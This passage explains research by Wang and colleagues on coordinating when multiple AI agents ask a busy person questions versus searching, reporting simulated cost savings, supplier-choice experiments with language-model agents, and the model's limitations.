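### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the best possible plan in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. The policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking.

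Most of that saving came from planning each task well. A policy that planned each task well but ignored the competition for the person's attention averaged only 1.24% above the optimum, though it was 21% above in the worst case. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12.1% lower than that of the policy that ignored the competition.

The researchers also tested the policies with language-model agents, which had to choose the cheapest supplier that could meet a deadline they didn't know. A search returned six documents, most or all of them irrelevant or out of date. The researchers ran each policy on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the policy that ignored the competition.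 The savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, but the average was close to the model's prediction of 9.4%. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 supplier choices, and a script played the person and always gave the correct deadline. The experiment therefore tested when agents ask, not whether they can recognize what they don't know, which was their main weakness in iPrefBench. The policy also needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy's worst cost was about 10% above the optimum.

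In this model, an agent can't act on a guess and fix the result later. Wang and colleagues leave that option for future work. Allowing it would change which questions are worth asking Alice. For example, the agent could make a refundable booking without asking, leaving her free to answer a question where she couldn't undo a mistake.
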